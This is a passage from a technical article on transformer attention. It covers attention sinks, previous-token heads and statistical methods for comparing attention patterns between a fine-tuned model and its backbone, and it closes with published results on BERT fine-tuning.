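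Losing a previous-token head should therefore damage literal copying, unless another head performs the same function. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) disabled the induction heads that copy individual tokens, and models then paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. Other induction heads, which copy whole words by meaning, still worked. If a fine-tuned model starts paraphrasing when it should quote, its previous-token and induction heads are a sensible place to look for the cause.

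The survival of a previous-token head is harder to interpret, because such heads also have other uses. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) notes that models may learn them to join word pieces into words. In one experiment, the researchers inserted the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model into a randomly initialised one. The highest prefix-matching score among later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, although those heads were untrained. That is still low, but it suggests that later heads can begin to use previous-token information whatever it was originally for.

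### How the first token becomes a sink

A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. At most positions, no earlier token is useful to the apostrophe head, and it puts its weight on the start token. The first token suits this role because it is the only one that every later position can attend to. This works only if the token's key matches most queries and its value adds little to the output.

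In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that from an early layer onwards, the first token's residual-stream vector is far longer than those of other tokens, with a few coordinates accounting for most of its length. Normalisation removes the extra length but leaves those coordinates dominant. The resulting key is short but points in nearly the same direction as most queries. A key a quarter as long as the others would still get twice their score if its cosine with the query were 0.8 and theirs were 0.1.

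The first token's value is also short. If it were exactly zero, the head's output at position $i$ would be

$$h_i = (1-s_i)\,W_O\sum_{j\ge 2} r_j v_j ,$$

where $s_i$ is the sink mass and $r_j$ are the renormalised weights, as before. The sink then acts as a volume control. Raising the sink mass from 0.60 to 0.80 with the same $r_j$ and values halves what the head writes without changing its direction. A real first token has a small value rather than none, so this is only approximate.

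The first token gets its unusual vector partly because it can attend only to itself. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the process in Llama-2-7B. Every later token receives an average of several values, which varies less than a single value. For example, an equal average of four independent values has a quarter of their variance. The first token's attention output comes from a single value, so it varies more. In the layer before the sink appears, one MLP neuron responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to the others, and it writes huge values into a few coordinates.

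To test this account, Li, Jiang and colleagues stopped a token at index 10 from attending to anything before it, and it became a sink. Amplifying the difference between its attention output and the average output also created a sink, but increasing that output's norm did not. In Llama-2, then, a token in the middle of a text can become a sink if its attention output resembles that of a first token.

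In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar process in LLaMA3.1-8B. Even without a start token, the first two layers turn almost any first token into a long vector pointing in nearly the same direction. They attribute this to the causal mask, which keeps other tokens from mixing into the first token's attention output, and to the MLPs, which amplify that output.

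The sink in GPT-2 has a different cause. Its queries include a learned constant, $q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q$, so every attention score contains the term $b_Q \cdot W_K x_j$. This term depends only on the attended token, $j$, so a token with a large value attracts attention from every position. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) found that the term is much larger for the first token than for any other. The first-layer MLP turns the vector for position 1 into extreme values in three coordinates, which are among those where $b_Q$ and $W_K$ have the most effect.

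They intervened on each part of this mechanism in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, using 300 texts of 40 tokens. The figures below are the average attention that tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first token in layers 4 to 11:

| Intervention in GPT-2 | Attention to the first token |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's own vector to zero, keep its position vector | 0.561 |
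| Set the query constant to zero in every layer | 0.251 |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 |
| Set the key weights for the three extreme coordinates to zero | 0.367 |
| Set the key weights for three random coordinates to zero | 0.563 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |

The main disagreement about mechanism is whether the first-token sink depends on the token's position vector or on the causal mask. In GPT-2, it depends heavily on the position vector and hardly at all on which token comes first. Replacing that vector nearly removes the sink even though the first token still attends only to itself, so the causal mask isn't enough to maintain the sink in this model. In Llama-2, preventing a token from attending to earlier tokens is enough to create a sink, without changing the token's position.

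Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures build sinks in different ways. Many models with strong sinks have no query constant, and others have sinks without MLPs or without position encodings. That seems to me the right reading of the two sets of interventions, so a finding about which weights maintain the sink in one model may not apply to another.

### What the sink is for

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* argues that sinks keep a model from mixing its tokens too much. Each attention layer adds averages of earlier tokens to every position, and after enough averaging the vectors at different positions become hard to tell apart. The paper derives an upper limit on how much a change to one token can affect another. Each route between the two tokens contributes to this limit in proportion to the product of the attention weights along it. If three heads on a route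 each put 0.8 of their attention on the sink, that product is at most $0.2^3 = 0.008$.

In Gemma 7B, changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", disturbed the other tokens' vectors much more without the start token. This fits the theory, but removing the start token also gives the model input unlike its training data, which could itself cause the instability.

A better test varied the length of the texts used in pretraining. Longer texts allow more mixing, so they should produce stronger sinks. Models of about 120 million parameters developed almost no sinks when trained on texts of 128 tokens and many more when trained on longer texts, although the total number of training tokens was the same and the losses were similar. Larger models in the Llama 3.1 family also have more strong sinks. With a strict threshold of 0.8, the sink rate is 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion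 and 78% at 405 billion.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the sink as a statistical by-product of a difference between the first token and the averaged ones that exists before any training. But the sink appears only with training. In a 60-million-parameter model, Gu and colleagues saw it emerge between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps, and it did not appear when they trained the model on too little data. The initial difference can explain why the sink forms on the first token, but not why training produces a sink at all.

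Peng and colleagues treat the sink as a stable reference point that lets heads switch off, and they report that models which form it earlier perform better. Their results give this only limited support. Among ordinary models trained at three learning rates, the one with the lowest sink rate (33%) had the highest average benchmark score. A design with almost no sinks, which gives heads another way to switch off, did about as well as their method for strengthening sinks. The evidence more strongly supports the claim that models benefit from some way of limiting what heads write than the claim that they need a first-token sink to do it.

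### When the sink weakens, moves or disappears

Gu and colleagues measured the sink rate on ordinary text, on random tokens, and on one random token repeated throughout the text:

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One repeated token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT2-XL | 77.00% | 70.29% | 62.28% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49% | 75.21% | 0.00% |
| LLaMA2-7B Base | 92.47% | 90.13% | 0.00% |
| LLaMA3-8B Base | 99.02% | 91.23% | 0.00% |

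Over 90% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B still have a sink when the input is random tokens, which have no meaning for the model to process. When one token is repeated throughout the input, a model with RoPE gives every copy the same residual-stream vector, because attention averages identical values and the average equals any one of them. All the copies then have the extreme coordinates that normally mark the first token, and attention spreads out among them. GPT-2 adds a different vector at each position, so its first token remains distinguishable.

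The effect of removing the start token depends heavily on the model. The first two rows below come from *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, and the other two from Peng and colleagues. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the text, so lower is better:

| Model | Sink rate with start token | Sink rate without | Loss with | Loss without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 120M parameters, start token always first in pretraining | 90.84% | 0.05% | 2.69 | 7.56 |
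| 120M parameters, no fixed first token in pretraining | 65.10% | 65.15% | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 93.69% | 89.40% | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.45% | 1.87% | 2.44 | 2.39 |

In Llama3.1-8B, the small decrease comes almost entirely from the first two layers. From the third layer on, the sink rate is 95.39% with the start token and 95.35% without it. Peng and colleagues suggest that Mistral depends on the start token because it uses sliding-window attention, in which later tokens can no longer attend to the first one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the small model in the first row could always attend to its start token and lost its sink too. Whether other tokens ever came first in pretraining may matter more.

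The losses are also hard to explain with a single account. Without the start token and the sink, the small model's predictions collapse, but Mistral's improve slightly. However, Peng and colleagues used texts of at most 64 tokens, and any damage from excessive mixing should be greater in longer texts.

Architectural changes can remove the sink while still allowing heads to be switched off. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by learned gate values between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. Average attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. Peng and colleagues found sink rates below 1% in gated models with over a billion parameters. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, did not find that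 gating had this effect, but their models had only about a million parameters.

In a gated model, fine-tuning could turn off a head's output by changing its gate, without changing the attention pattern in that layer. Sink mass is then a poor measure of how active the head is.

Gu and colleagues also removed the sink by giving each head an extra learned key with a value of zero, which absorbed the unused attention. The first-token sink rate fell from 18% to zero, with almost no change in loss. In a billion-parameter model, replacing softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to 1 reduced the sink rate from 45% to 2.5% and raised the loss only from 3.07 to 3.10.

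Sinks can also form away from the first token, so *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) locates each model's sink by its extreme activations instead of assuming it is at the first token. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports additional sinks in middle layers. In DeepSeek-14B, tokens at positions such as 1,120 and 2,768 behave normally until layer 22, where an MLP turns them into sinks. These secondary sinks are absent or very weak in small base models but become prominent after further training on large amounts of mathematics. Measures of attention to the first token would miss this change, or show only that the main sink weakens in the same layers.

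### What survival under fine-tuning can show

The first-token sink in LLaMA3-8B and the previous-token pattern of GPT-2's head 4.11 both persist when random tokens replace the entire text. Since neither pattern depends much on what the text is about, there is little reason to expect training on contracts or medical notes to disturb them, even if it greatly changes how the model handles those documents.

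A large first-token vector also gives the sink some protection from change. Peng and colleagues show that adding a small change $\delta$ to a residual-stream vector $x$ changes the normalised vector by approximately $\delta_\perp / r(x)$, where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of $\delta$ perpendicular to $x$ and $r(x)$ is the root-mean-square size of $x$'s entries. If the first token's vector is 100 times larger than another token's, the same perpendicular change turns it only a hundredth as far. Their argument concerns pretraining, but it should apply to fine-tuning too. The vector's size protects only its direction, so changes to the QK weights could still weaken the sink.

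The sink's survival can be very weak evidence that fine-tuning left the computation behind a behaviour unchanged. To use made-up numbers, suppose the sink survives in 98% of fine-tuning runs that leave that computation unchanged and in 95% of runs that alter it. Finding the sink intact then multiplies the odds of "unchanged" by $0.98/0.95$, or about 1.03, which raises a 50% probability to just under 51%. Losing the sink would be stronger evidence, multiplying the odds of "altered" by 2.5, provided that both models had received the same start token.

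Heads whose attention depends on the content of the text are a better test. Mistral-7B's sink rate is 22 percentage points lower on random tokens than on ordinary text, so at least a fifth of its heads behave differently on the two. The apostrophe head in Gemma switches between the previous token and the sink depending on the input. If fine-tuning changes when such a head switches, comparing the original and fine-tuned models on the relevant tokens could reveal the change, even if their averages over the whole text are almost identical.

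## How to set up a fair comparison between the fine-tuned model and its backbone

Giving only one of the models a start token creates differences in their attention patterns that fine-tuning did not cause, and averaging over too many tokens or heads hides real differences. The steps below are in order, and most take little time or compute, apart from training a few extra models.

### Give both models the same tokens

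Both models should receive the same sequence of token IDs. The same text can produce different IDs because the two models may have different tokeniser settings, and in some models leaving out the start token removes most of the attention sink.

A fine-tuned assistant normally receives text in a chat template, which uses markers to separate the user's messages from the model's. Its backbone normally doesn't. A fair comparison runs both models on the same text, once with the template and once without it. A difference that appears only with the template could come from the backbone's unfamiliarity with the markers, which it may rarely have seen in pretraining. If fine-tuning added new tokens to the vocabulary, the backbone has no vectors for them, so the comparison has to use text without them.

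Programs that process several texts at once add padding tokens to the shorter ones. If the padding is on the left, the first column of the attention pattern is for a padding token, and code that reads sink mass from that column will return zero. Running one text at a time avoids this. Otherwise, both models need the same padding mask, and the code must find the first real token of each text and skip the padding rows.

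It is tempting to let each model answer the same prompt and compare attention over the two answers, but the models then read different texts. Write $m_F(x)$ for the value of a measure when the fine-tuned model reads text $x$, $m_B(x)$ for the backbone's value, and $x_F$ and $x_B$ for the texts that the two models wrote. Then

$$m_F(x_F) - m_B(x_B) = \bigl[m_F(x_B) - m_B(x_B)\bigr] + \bigl[m_F(x_F) - m_F(x_B)\bigr].$$

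The left bracket is the effect of changing the model on the same text, and the right bracket is the effect of then changing the text. In an invented example, a head's mean distance is 40 tokens in the backbone's short answers and 90 tokens in the fine-tuned model's long ones. If the fine-tuned model averages 41 tokens on the backbone's answers, the change in the model accounts for 1 token of the 50-token difference and the longer text accounts for the other 49.

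To study attention during generation, an experimenter can save the answer each model writes and run both models on both answers. The four resulting values show whether the effect of fine-tuning depends on which model wrote the text.

### Use three sets of texts

Comparing the two models on general text, such as encyclopedia articles, shows whether fine-tuning changed attention everywhere. Comparing them on text from the fine-tuning task, held out from training, shows changes that depend on the subject or format. The most informative prompts are those on which the two models behave differently, because only those prompts have a change in behaviour to explain. They should be paired with similar prompts on which the models behave alike, so that an effect of the wording isn't mistaken for a cause of the change in behaviour. Researchers should fix both sets of prompts before looking at the attention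 patterns.

Comparing two models only on general text can miss large differences between them. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it, had nearly the same average attention entropy on short children's stories. But when Faumi and Sumanathilaka gave both models sentences of the form "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", GPT-2 preferred the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. A fine-tuned model and its backbone could also have similar attention entropy on general text but perform differently on a specific task.

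For these sentences, Faumi and Sumanathilaka used a more specific measure, the final token's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated name. A measure designed for the behaviour in question is a useful addition to the four general ones.

Reporting the final row of each prompt separately also helps, because the model predicts the first token of its answer from that position. In a 200-token prompt, a change of 0.5 in one weight of the final row moves the average over the last 198 rows by only 0.0025.

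### Get the attention weights out of the model

Most current software computes attention with fused kernels, which are GPU programs that do the scoring, the softmax and the averaging of values in one operation. They return the head's output but not its attention weights. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, explain why for the best-known kernel, FlashAttention. It reads the keys in blocks and adds each block's contribution to the output immediately. For each row $i$ it keeps only the largest score so far, $m_i$, and a running total $\ell_i$ of the exponentials of the scores, each taken relative to $m_i$. If $S_{ij}$ is the score after scaling and masking, the attention weight is

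$$A_{ij} = e^{S_{ij}-L_i}, \qquad L_i = m_i + \ln \ell_i .$$

The kernel knows $L_i$ only after the last block, and by then it has discarded the earlier scores.

The simplest solution is to switch off the fused kernel. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the "eager" setting does this and builds the full attention matrix in memory, where other code can read it. This is slow for long texts but usually good enough for a comparison.

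The alternative is to keep the kernel and recompute the attention weights. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* did this by intercepting each call to the kernel during a normal run and computing the softmax from the model's own queries and keys. The calculation has to include the kernel's mask and scale, and for one model it also needed an extra normalisation of queries and keys. In models with RoPE, it must use the rotated queries and keys.

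The attention mask is easy to get wrong. According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends* documentation page, if a user adds a custom attention function without a matching mask function, the library passes no mask, and tokens can attend to later text without any error message. The same page describes another common mistake, which is to mark permitted positions with 1 and forbidden ones with 0 in a mask that the software adds to the scores. This doesn't block the forbidden positions, because adding 0 leaves their scores unchanged.

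Checking that rows sum to 1 and that later tokens get zero weight will reveal some of these errors. A stronger check is to multiply the recomputed weights by the values and compare the result with the kernel's output, which it should match up to rounding.

For very long texts, Blum and colleagues wrote a modified kernel that exports only the attention weights above a threshold $\tau$. Each row of weights sums to 1, so at most $1/\tau$ weights per row can exceed the threshold, which limits memory use. With 16,000-token inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, the modified kernel increased the time per generated token by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for recomputing the weights. The kernel works for measuring attention sinks and strong previous-token heads but not entropy, because with a threshold of 0.01, a head that attends evenly to 200 tokens exports nothing.

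### Run checks with known answers

The first step is to compare the backbone with itself. Every difference should be zero, or very close to it if the two runs use different batch sizes and so round differently. Differences between the backbone and the fine-tuned model that are no larger than this rounding error are not evidence that fine-tuning changed anything. Both models should use the same number format and extraction method, with dropout (the random switching-off of units in training) turned off.

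The first layer provides a second check with a known result. If fine-tuning froze the token vectors, any position vectors, the first normalisation step and the first layer's query and key weights, the two models' first-layer attention patterns must match. If they don't, the inputs differ, the extraction is faulty, or training changed more weights than its documentation lists.

An exact match in every layer is suspicious too, because if a LoRA adapter fails to load, the program may compare the backbone with itself without reporting an error. The fine-tuned model should therefore show its changed behaviour in the same set-up used to record the attention patterns. Setting $\alpha$ to zero in the LoRA formula should turn the model back into the backbone, apart from any weights that training changed outside the adapter.

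### Compare heads before layers

Layer averages can hide a large change in one head, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026), two extra training objectives lowered the average entropy of an image model's individual heads. But the attention pattern averaged across heads had high entropy, because the heads concentrated on different parts of the image. A comparison should start with how many heads changed, which ones, and by how much.

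Pairing heads by number works here because the fine-tuned model began as a copy of the backbone. Pairing by number can mislead when the models have different depths. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, the average cosine similarity of attention patterns was 0.631 with layers paired by number and 0.894 with layers paired by relative depth.

Fine-tuning can in principle move a function from one head to another. If one head loses its previous-token attention and a neighbour gains about as much, the model as a whole may have lost nothing. Listing each model's strongest previous-token heads would show such a move.

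### Measure the difference between patterns directly

Two heads can match on all four summary measures and still attend to different tokens. Suppose that in both models a head gives 0.4 of its attention to the first token, 0.2 to the previous token and 0.4 to one other token. In the backbone, that other token is 5 tokens back at position 20 and 8 back at position 30. In the fine-tuned model, these two distances are swapped.

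Over these two rows, both models have the same sink mass (0.4), previous-token attention (0.2), entropy (1.055 nats) and distance profile. Yet 40% of the attention in each row has moved to a different token. If positions 12 and 15 contain two people's names, the head now attends to a different name at position 20.

*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* found that attention entropy stayed near its maximum through most layers of its models, even though the five most-attended items changed from layer to layer. The overlap between one layer's top five and the next's (shared items divided by all distinct items) was only 0.10 to 0.19.

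For this reason, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, added a direct comparison of attention patterns to their entropy measurements. Let $P$ be one row of a head's attention in the backbone and $Q$ the same row in the fine-tuned model. Four common ways to compare them are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, cosine similarity and the earth mover's distance (EMD):

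$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_j P_j \ln\frac{P_j}{Q_j}, \qquad \mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \quad M = \tfrac12(P+Q),$$

$$\cos(P,Q) = \frac{\sum_j P_j Q_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j P_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j Q_j^2}}, \qquad \mathrm{EMD}(P,Q) = \sum_k \Bigl|\sum_{j\le k}(P_j - Q_j)\Bigr| .$$

**KL divergence** is the average logarithm of how many times smaller each token's weight has become, weighted by the backbone's attention. Li, Sen and colleagues compute it for every row, then average over rows, texts and heads. It has a useful property for separating out the sink. If $s$ and $t$ are the first token's weights in $P$ and $Q$, and tildes mark the remaining weights renormalised to sum to 1, then

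$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = s\ln\frac{s}{t} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-t} + (1-s)\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde P\,\|\,\tilde Q).$$

The first two terms come from the change in the sink, and the last comes from everything else.

KL has no upper limit, which is a weakness. It is infinite if the backbone attends to a token whose weight in the fine-tuned model is exactly zero, which can happen through rounding. Code often avoids infinite values by replacing zeros with a small number, but the result then depends on that number. In the two-row example, KL is 5.2 nats with a replacement value of $10^{-6}$ and 7.9 nats with $10^{-9}$. KL also changes if $P$ and $Q$ swap places.

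Li, Sen and colleagues report average KL values of roughly 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B, and suggest that larger models need less change. A KL of 7 means that the tokens the backbone attended to typically kept about a thousandth of their former weight, which would be a drastic change for a whole layer. Near-zero weights can produce such values, so a result this large should be checked with a self-comparison and a second measure that has an upper limit.

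JS divergence between two attention rows ranges from 0 to $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. It stays finite when some weights are zero, and swapping the two models doesn't change its value. It reaches its maximum whenever the two rows put weight on no common tokens, so it can't show how far the attention has moved.

**Cosine similarity** is often applied to a head's whole attention pattern, with all rows joined into one vector. *DeformAr* (Younes, 2025) compares pretrained and fine-tuned models this way, head by head. Large weights dominate the result. If two rows both give 0.9 to the first token (the attention sink) and 0.1 to different other tokens, their cosine is 0.988, although they overlap only on the first token. Two unrelated heads can therefore look very similar, so a cosine needs a baseline from randomly paired heads.

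High similarity between attention patterns also doesn't guarantee that two heads have the same function. Some of DistilGPT-2's heads had patterns that correlated at up to 0.78 with those of the GPT-2 heads that pick out the right name, but none of those DistilGPT-2 heads favoured the right name.

**Earth mover's distance** is the least total movement needed to turn one row into the other, where movement is the attention weight moved times the number of tokens it travels. In the two-row example, it is $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$ tokens. It weights the sink heavily in long texts, because attention moved to or from the first token often travels far.

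The next table shows how much the choice matters. It starts from an invented attention row at position 101, with 0.6 on the first token, 0.2 on the token 50 positions back and 0.2 on the previous token.

| Change to the row | KL (nats) | JS (nats) | Cosine | EMD (tokens) | JS without the first token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sink grows to 0.8, other weights halve | 0.105 | 0.024 | 0.965 | 14.9 | 0 |
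| Previous-token attention moves one token further back | infinite | 0.139 | 0.909 | 0.2 | 0.347 |
| Attention to the token 50 back moves to the token 40 back | infinite | 0.139 | 0.909 | 2.0 | 0.347 |

Moving all of a previous-token head's attention one token further back would ruin that head and any induction head that depends on it. Measured by EMD, this change is 75 times smaller than the growth of the sink, but measured by JS, it is almost six times larger.

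JS divergence is the best default for most comparisons, computed once on the full attention rows and once with the first token removed and the remaining weights renormalised. Otherwise the first token, which acts as an attention sink, can dominate any of these metrics. For example, *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports an average attention entropy in LLaMA-8B of 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it. EMD can then describe how far the attention moved.

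### Find out how much change is normal

Almost any further training will change attention slightly, so a JS divergence of 0.012 means little without other models to compare with.

Repeating the fine-tuning with several random seeds shows how much the result varies from run to run. A head that changes in every run probably does so because of the data or the training method, while a change in only one run is more likely due to chance. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) trained the same model design with two seeds and found a statistically clear difference in loss of 0.013 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.021).

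Another useful comparison is with a copy of the backbone trained further on neutral text that resembles its pretraining data. The number of steps, the learning rate and the trained matrices should match those of the fine-tuning. If neutral training changes attention as much as fine-tuning does, the change isn't specific to the task.

A comparison that finds no change also needs a positive control, meaning a model whose attention is known to have changed. Without one, we can't tell whether attention stayed the same or the measure was too insensitive to detect a change. A contrast from Mosbach and colleagues could serve as this control. They fine-tuned two versions of RoBERTa, a model that reads text in both directions, to judge whether sentences are grammatical. In one, the classifier used only the first token's final vector, so that vector had to contain information from the whole sentence.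 In the other, the classifier used the average of all the tokens' vectors.

As expected, the entropy of the first token's attention rose strongly in the last three layers of the first-token version but changed little in the averaging version. Both versions were fine-tuned from the same backbone on the same data, so further training alone can't explain the difference.

An easier positive control is to multiply the queries of a few heads in the backbone by 0.9, which shrinks all their scores by a tenth. In the row (0.60, 0.10, 0.20, 0.10) from the earlier worked example, sink mass would fall to about 0.56. Repeating this with factors closer and closer to 1 shows the smallest change the comparison can detect.

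### Test for sameness as well as difference

A hundred texts of 500 tokens contain 50,000 rows of attention, but the rows are not independent, because those from the same text share a topic, a style and most of their visible tokens. If any two rows from the same text have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the overall average is $1 + 499 \times 0.2 \approx 101$ times what it would be with independent rows. The 50,000 rows then give an average about as precise as 500 independent rows would, and treating them as independent makes confidence intervals ten times too narrow.

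Attention heads aren't independent either, since they all read from the same residual stream. The solution is to average each measure within a text, subtract the backbone's average from the fine-tuned model's for the same text, and analyse the differences. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) pairs its observations in the same way, to keep variation between texts from hiding differences between conditions.

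If the texts are the units of analysis, the conclusions apply only to the two models compared. A general claim about a fine-tuning method requires several fine-tuned models, with each model as one unit. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) treats models as the units when it compares two measuring methods, averaging over seeds and then counting its ten models as ten observations.

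Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so testing each one at the 5% level will produce about 51 false alarms per measure if nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction, which Faumi and Sumanathilaka use, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.00005 here. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/1024$, the next with $0.05/1023$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

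A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the models match. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about compressed models that supposedly perform as well as their originals, because with few enough test items, no difference is detectable. To support a claim that the models match, the researcher first states a margin $m$, the largest difference too small to matter, and then tests whether the true difference is smaller than $m$.

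The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, one against a difference of $-m$ or lower and one against a difference of $+m$ or higher. If $\bar d$ is the average difference over $n$ texts and $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences, the models count as equivalent on that measure when

$$-m < \bar d - t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar d + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} < m ,$$

where $t$ is the 95th percentile of the t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. In other words, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between $-m$ and $m$. For a divergence, which can't be negative, only the upper limit matters.

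A difference can be statistically significant and still be small enough to count as equivalence. *NOLLI* (2026) tested language models on Korean and English versions of the same kinds of puzzles, with an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points. Four of the 12 models in its equivalence analysis had a statistically significant gap between the languages, but the gap was at most 4.8 points, and all 12 counted as equivalent.

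The hardest choice is the equivalence margin, which for attention measures should be larger than the typical difference between seeds and smaller than any change known to affect behaviour. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* shows how a control can reveal that a margin is too wide. With a margin of 0.03 in loss, all ten pairs of similar designs counted as equivalent. The control, a deliberately different design, did not, because its 90% interval of −0.041 to −0.025 extended beyond the margin. It would have passed with a margin of 0.05, which the paper also tried.

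If there is no good basis for choosing a margin, a study can report the smallest one its data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls this an exclusion bound. It rules out larger differences but does not show that smaller ones are negligible.

Showing that all 1,024 heads are equivalent requires every head to pass the equivalence test at the 5% level. This needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because the claim can't be made if even one head fails. Claiming equivalence only for the heads that passed does require a correction.

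### A small example with invented numbers

Suppose a model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and each of the three sets contains 100 texts. The following table gives the median JS divergence over all heads, in nats, with the first token removed. All numbers are invented.

| Models compared | General text | Task text | Prompts where behaviour differs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Backbone and itself | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
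| Two fine-tuning seeds | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Backbone and neutral training | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Backbone and fine-tuned model | 0.012 | 0.019 | 0.046 |
| Backbone and positive control | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.092 |

On general text, fine-tuning changed attention hardly more than neutral training did. On the prompts where behaviour differs, it changed attention about four times as much as neutral training did, and far more than attention differed between seeds. Measuring only on general text would therefore have led to the conclusion that attention had stayed the same.

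Next, the researcher tests four individual heads on the prompts where behaviour differs. The researcher chose a margin of 0.03 for previous-token attention before seeing the results. In the head names, the number before the dot is the layer.

| Head | Mean difference | Standard deviation over texts | 90% interval | p-value for a difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.7 | −0.012 | 0.06 | −0.022 to −0.002 | 0.048 |
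| 12.4 | −0.015 | 0.15 | −0.040 to 0.010 | 0.32 |
| 18.21 | −0.080 | 0.10 | −0.097 to −0.063 | below 0.00001 |
| 25.0 | 0.001 | 0.04 | −0.006 to 0.008 | 0.80 |

Head 25.0 shows no detectable difference and is equivalent within the margin. Head 3.7 is also equivalent, although its p-value is below 0.05. That p-value would not be significant after correction for testing 1,024 heads.

People are most likely to misread the result for head 12.4, which is inconclusive. Its p-value of 0.32 doesn't show that the head is unchanged, because the interval includes a fall of 0.04, which exceeds the margin. If there were truly no difference, we would need about $(2.93\,s/m)^2$ texts, or 215 in this case, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence.

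Only head 18.21 has clearly changed by more than the margin. If the other 31 heads in its layer stayed the same, its fall of 0.08 would lower the layer's mean by just 0.0025, and a test on layer means could well find the two models equivalent. The next step is to check this head in the other fine-tuning seeds and in the model trained on neutral text. If it also falls by 0.08 in the neutral-text model, the task data did not cause the change. If it doesn't, the head is a good candidate for an experiment that restores the backbone's attention pattern in the fine-tuned model to test whether the old behaviour returns.

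## What published comparisons have found

Researchers have compared attention before and after fine-tuning since at least 2019, first in small text classifiers and later in chat models, image models and models of brain activity. Their studies rarely use the same measure, so the sizes of the changes they report usually can't be meaningfully compared. It is more useful to compare which parts of the attention pattern stayed the same, in which direction the rest changed, and in which layers.

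### The last two layers of BERT

BERT, which Google released in 2018, lets each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-layer version on seven English language tasks from the GLUE benchmark, including judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. For each of the model's 144 attention heads, they computed the cosine similarity between the full attention patterns before and after fine-tuning, averaged over up to 1,000 texts per task.

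Fine-tuning changed the last two layers most on six of the seven tasks, all except QQP, which uses pairs of questions. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that these layers hold the task-specific features behind the average score improvement of 35.9 points.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Without fine-tuning, BERT scored 49.1% on the two-way sentiment task, about what an untrained classifier would get by guessing. Some of the 35.9-point gain could therefore come from training the classifier on top of BERT, and some from changes to value weights or MLPs in any layer. A map of where attention changed doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

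They also disabled heads one at a time by making them attend equally to every token. On every task, disabling certain heads raised accuracy, by up to 1.2 points. Disabling all twelve heads of the first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. But RTE has fewer than 300 validation examples, so that gain is about nine sentence pairs and could easily be due to chance.

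Their findings about particular tokens have held up better. BERT's input starts with a special classification token and has a separator after each sentence. These tokens receive heavy attention, much as the first token does in a GPT-style model. On all seven tasks, early layers attended heavily to the classification token and later layers to the separator, which Kovaleva and colleagues attribute to pretraining. After fine-tuning, some heads attended more to nouns and direct objects on three of the tasks, and more to negation words on another. These increases were negligible compared with the attention on the special tokens, so they would hardly change a cosine similarity computed over the whole pattern.

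### What the classifier reads

The RoBERTa experiment from the previous section explains at least part of the late-layer change. Mosbach and colleagues found the same pattern with earth mover's distance as with entropy. The first token's attention changed most in layers 11 and 12 of the version whose classifier read only that token. It changed much less in the averaging version, where entropy in the last layer even fell slightly.

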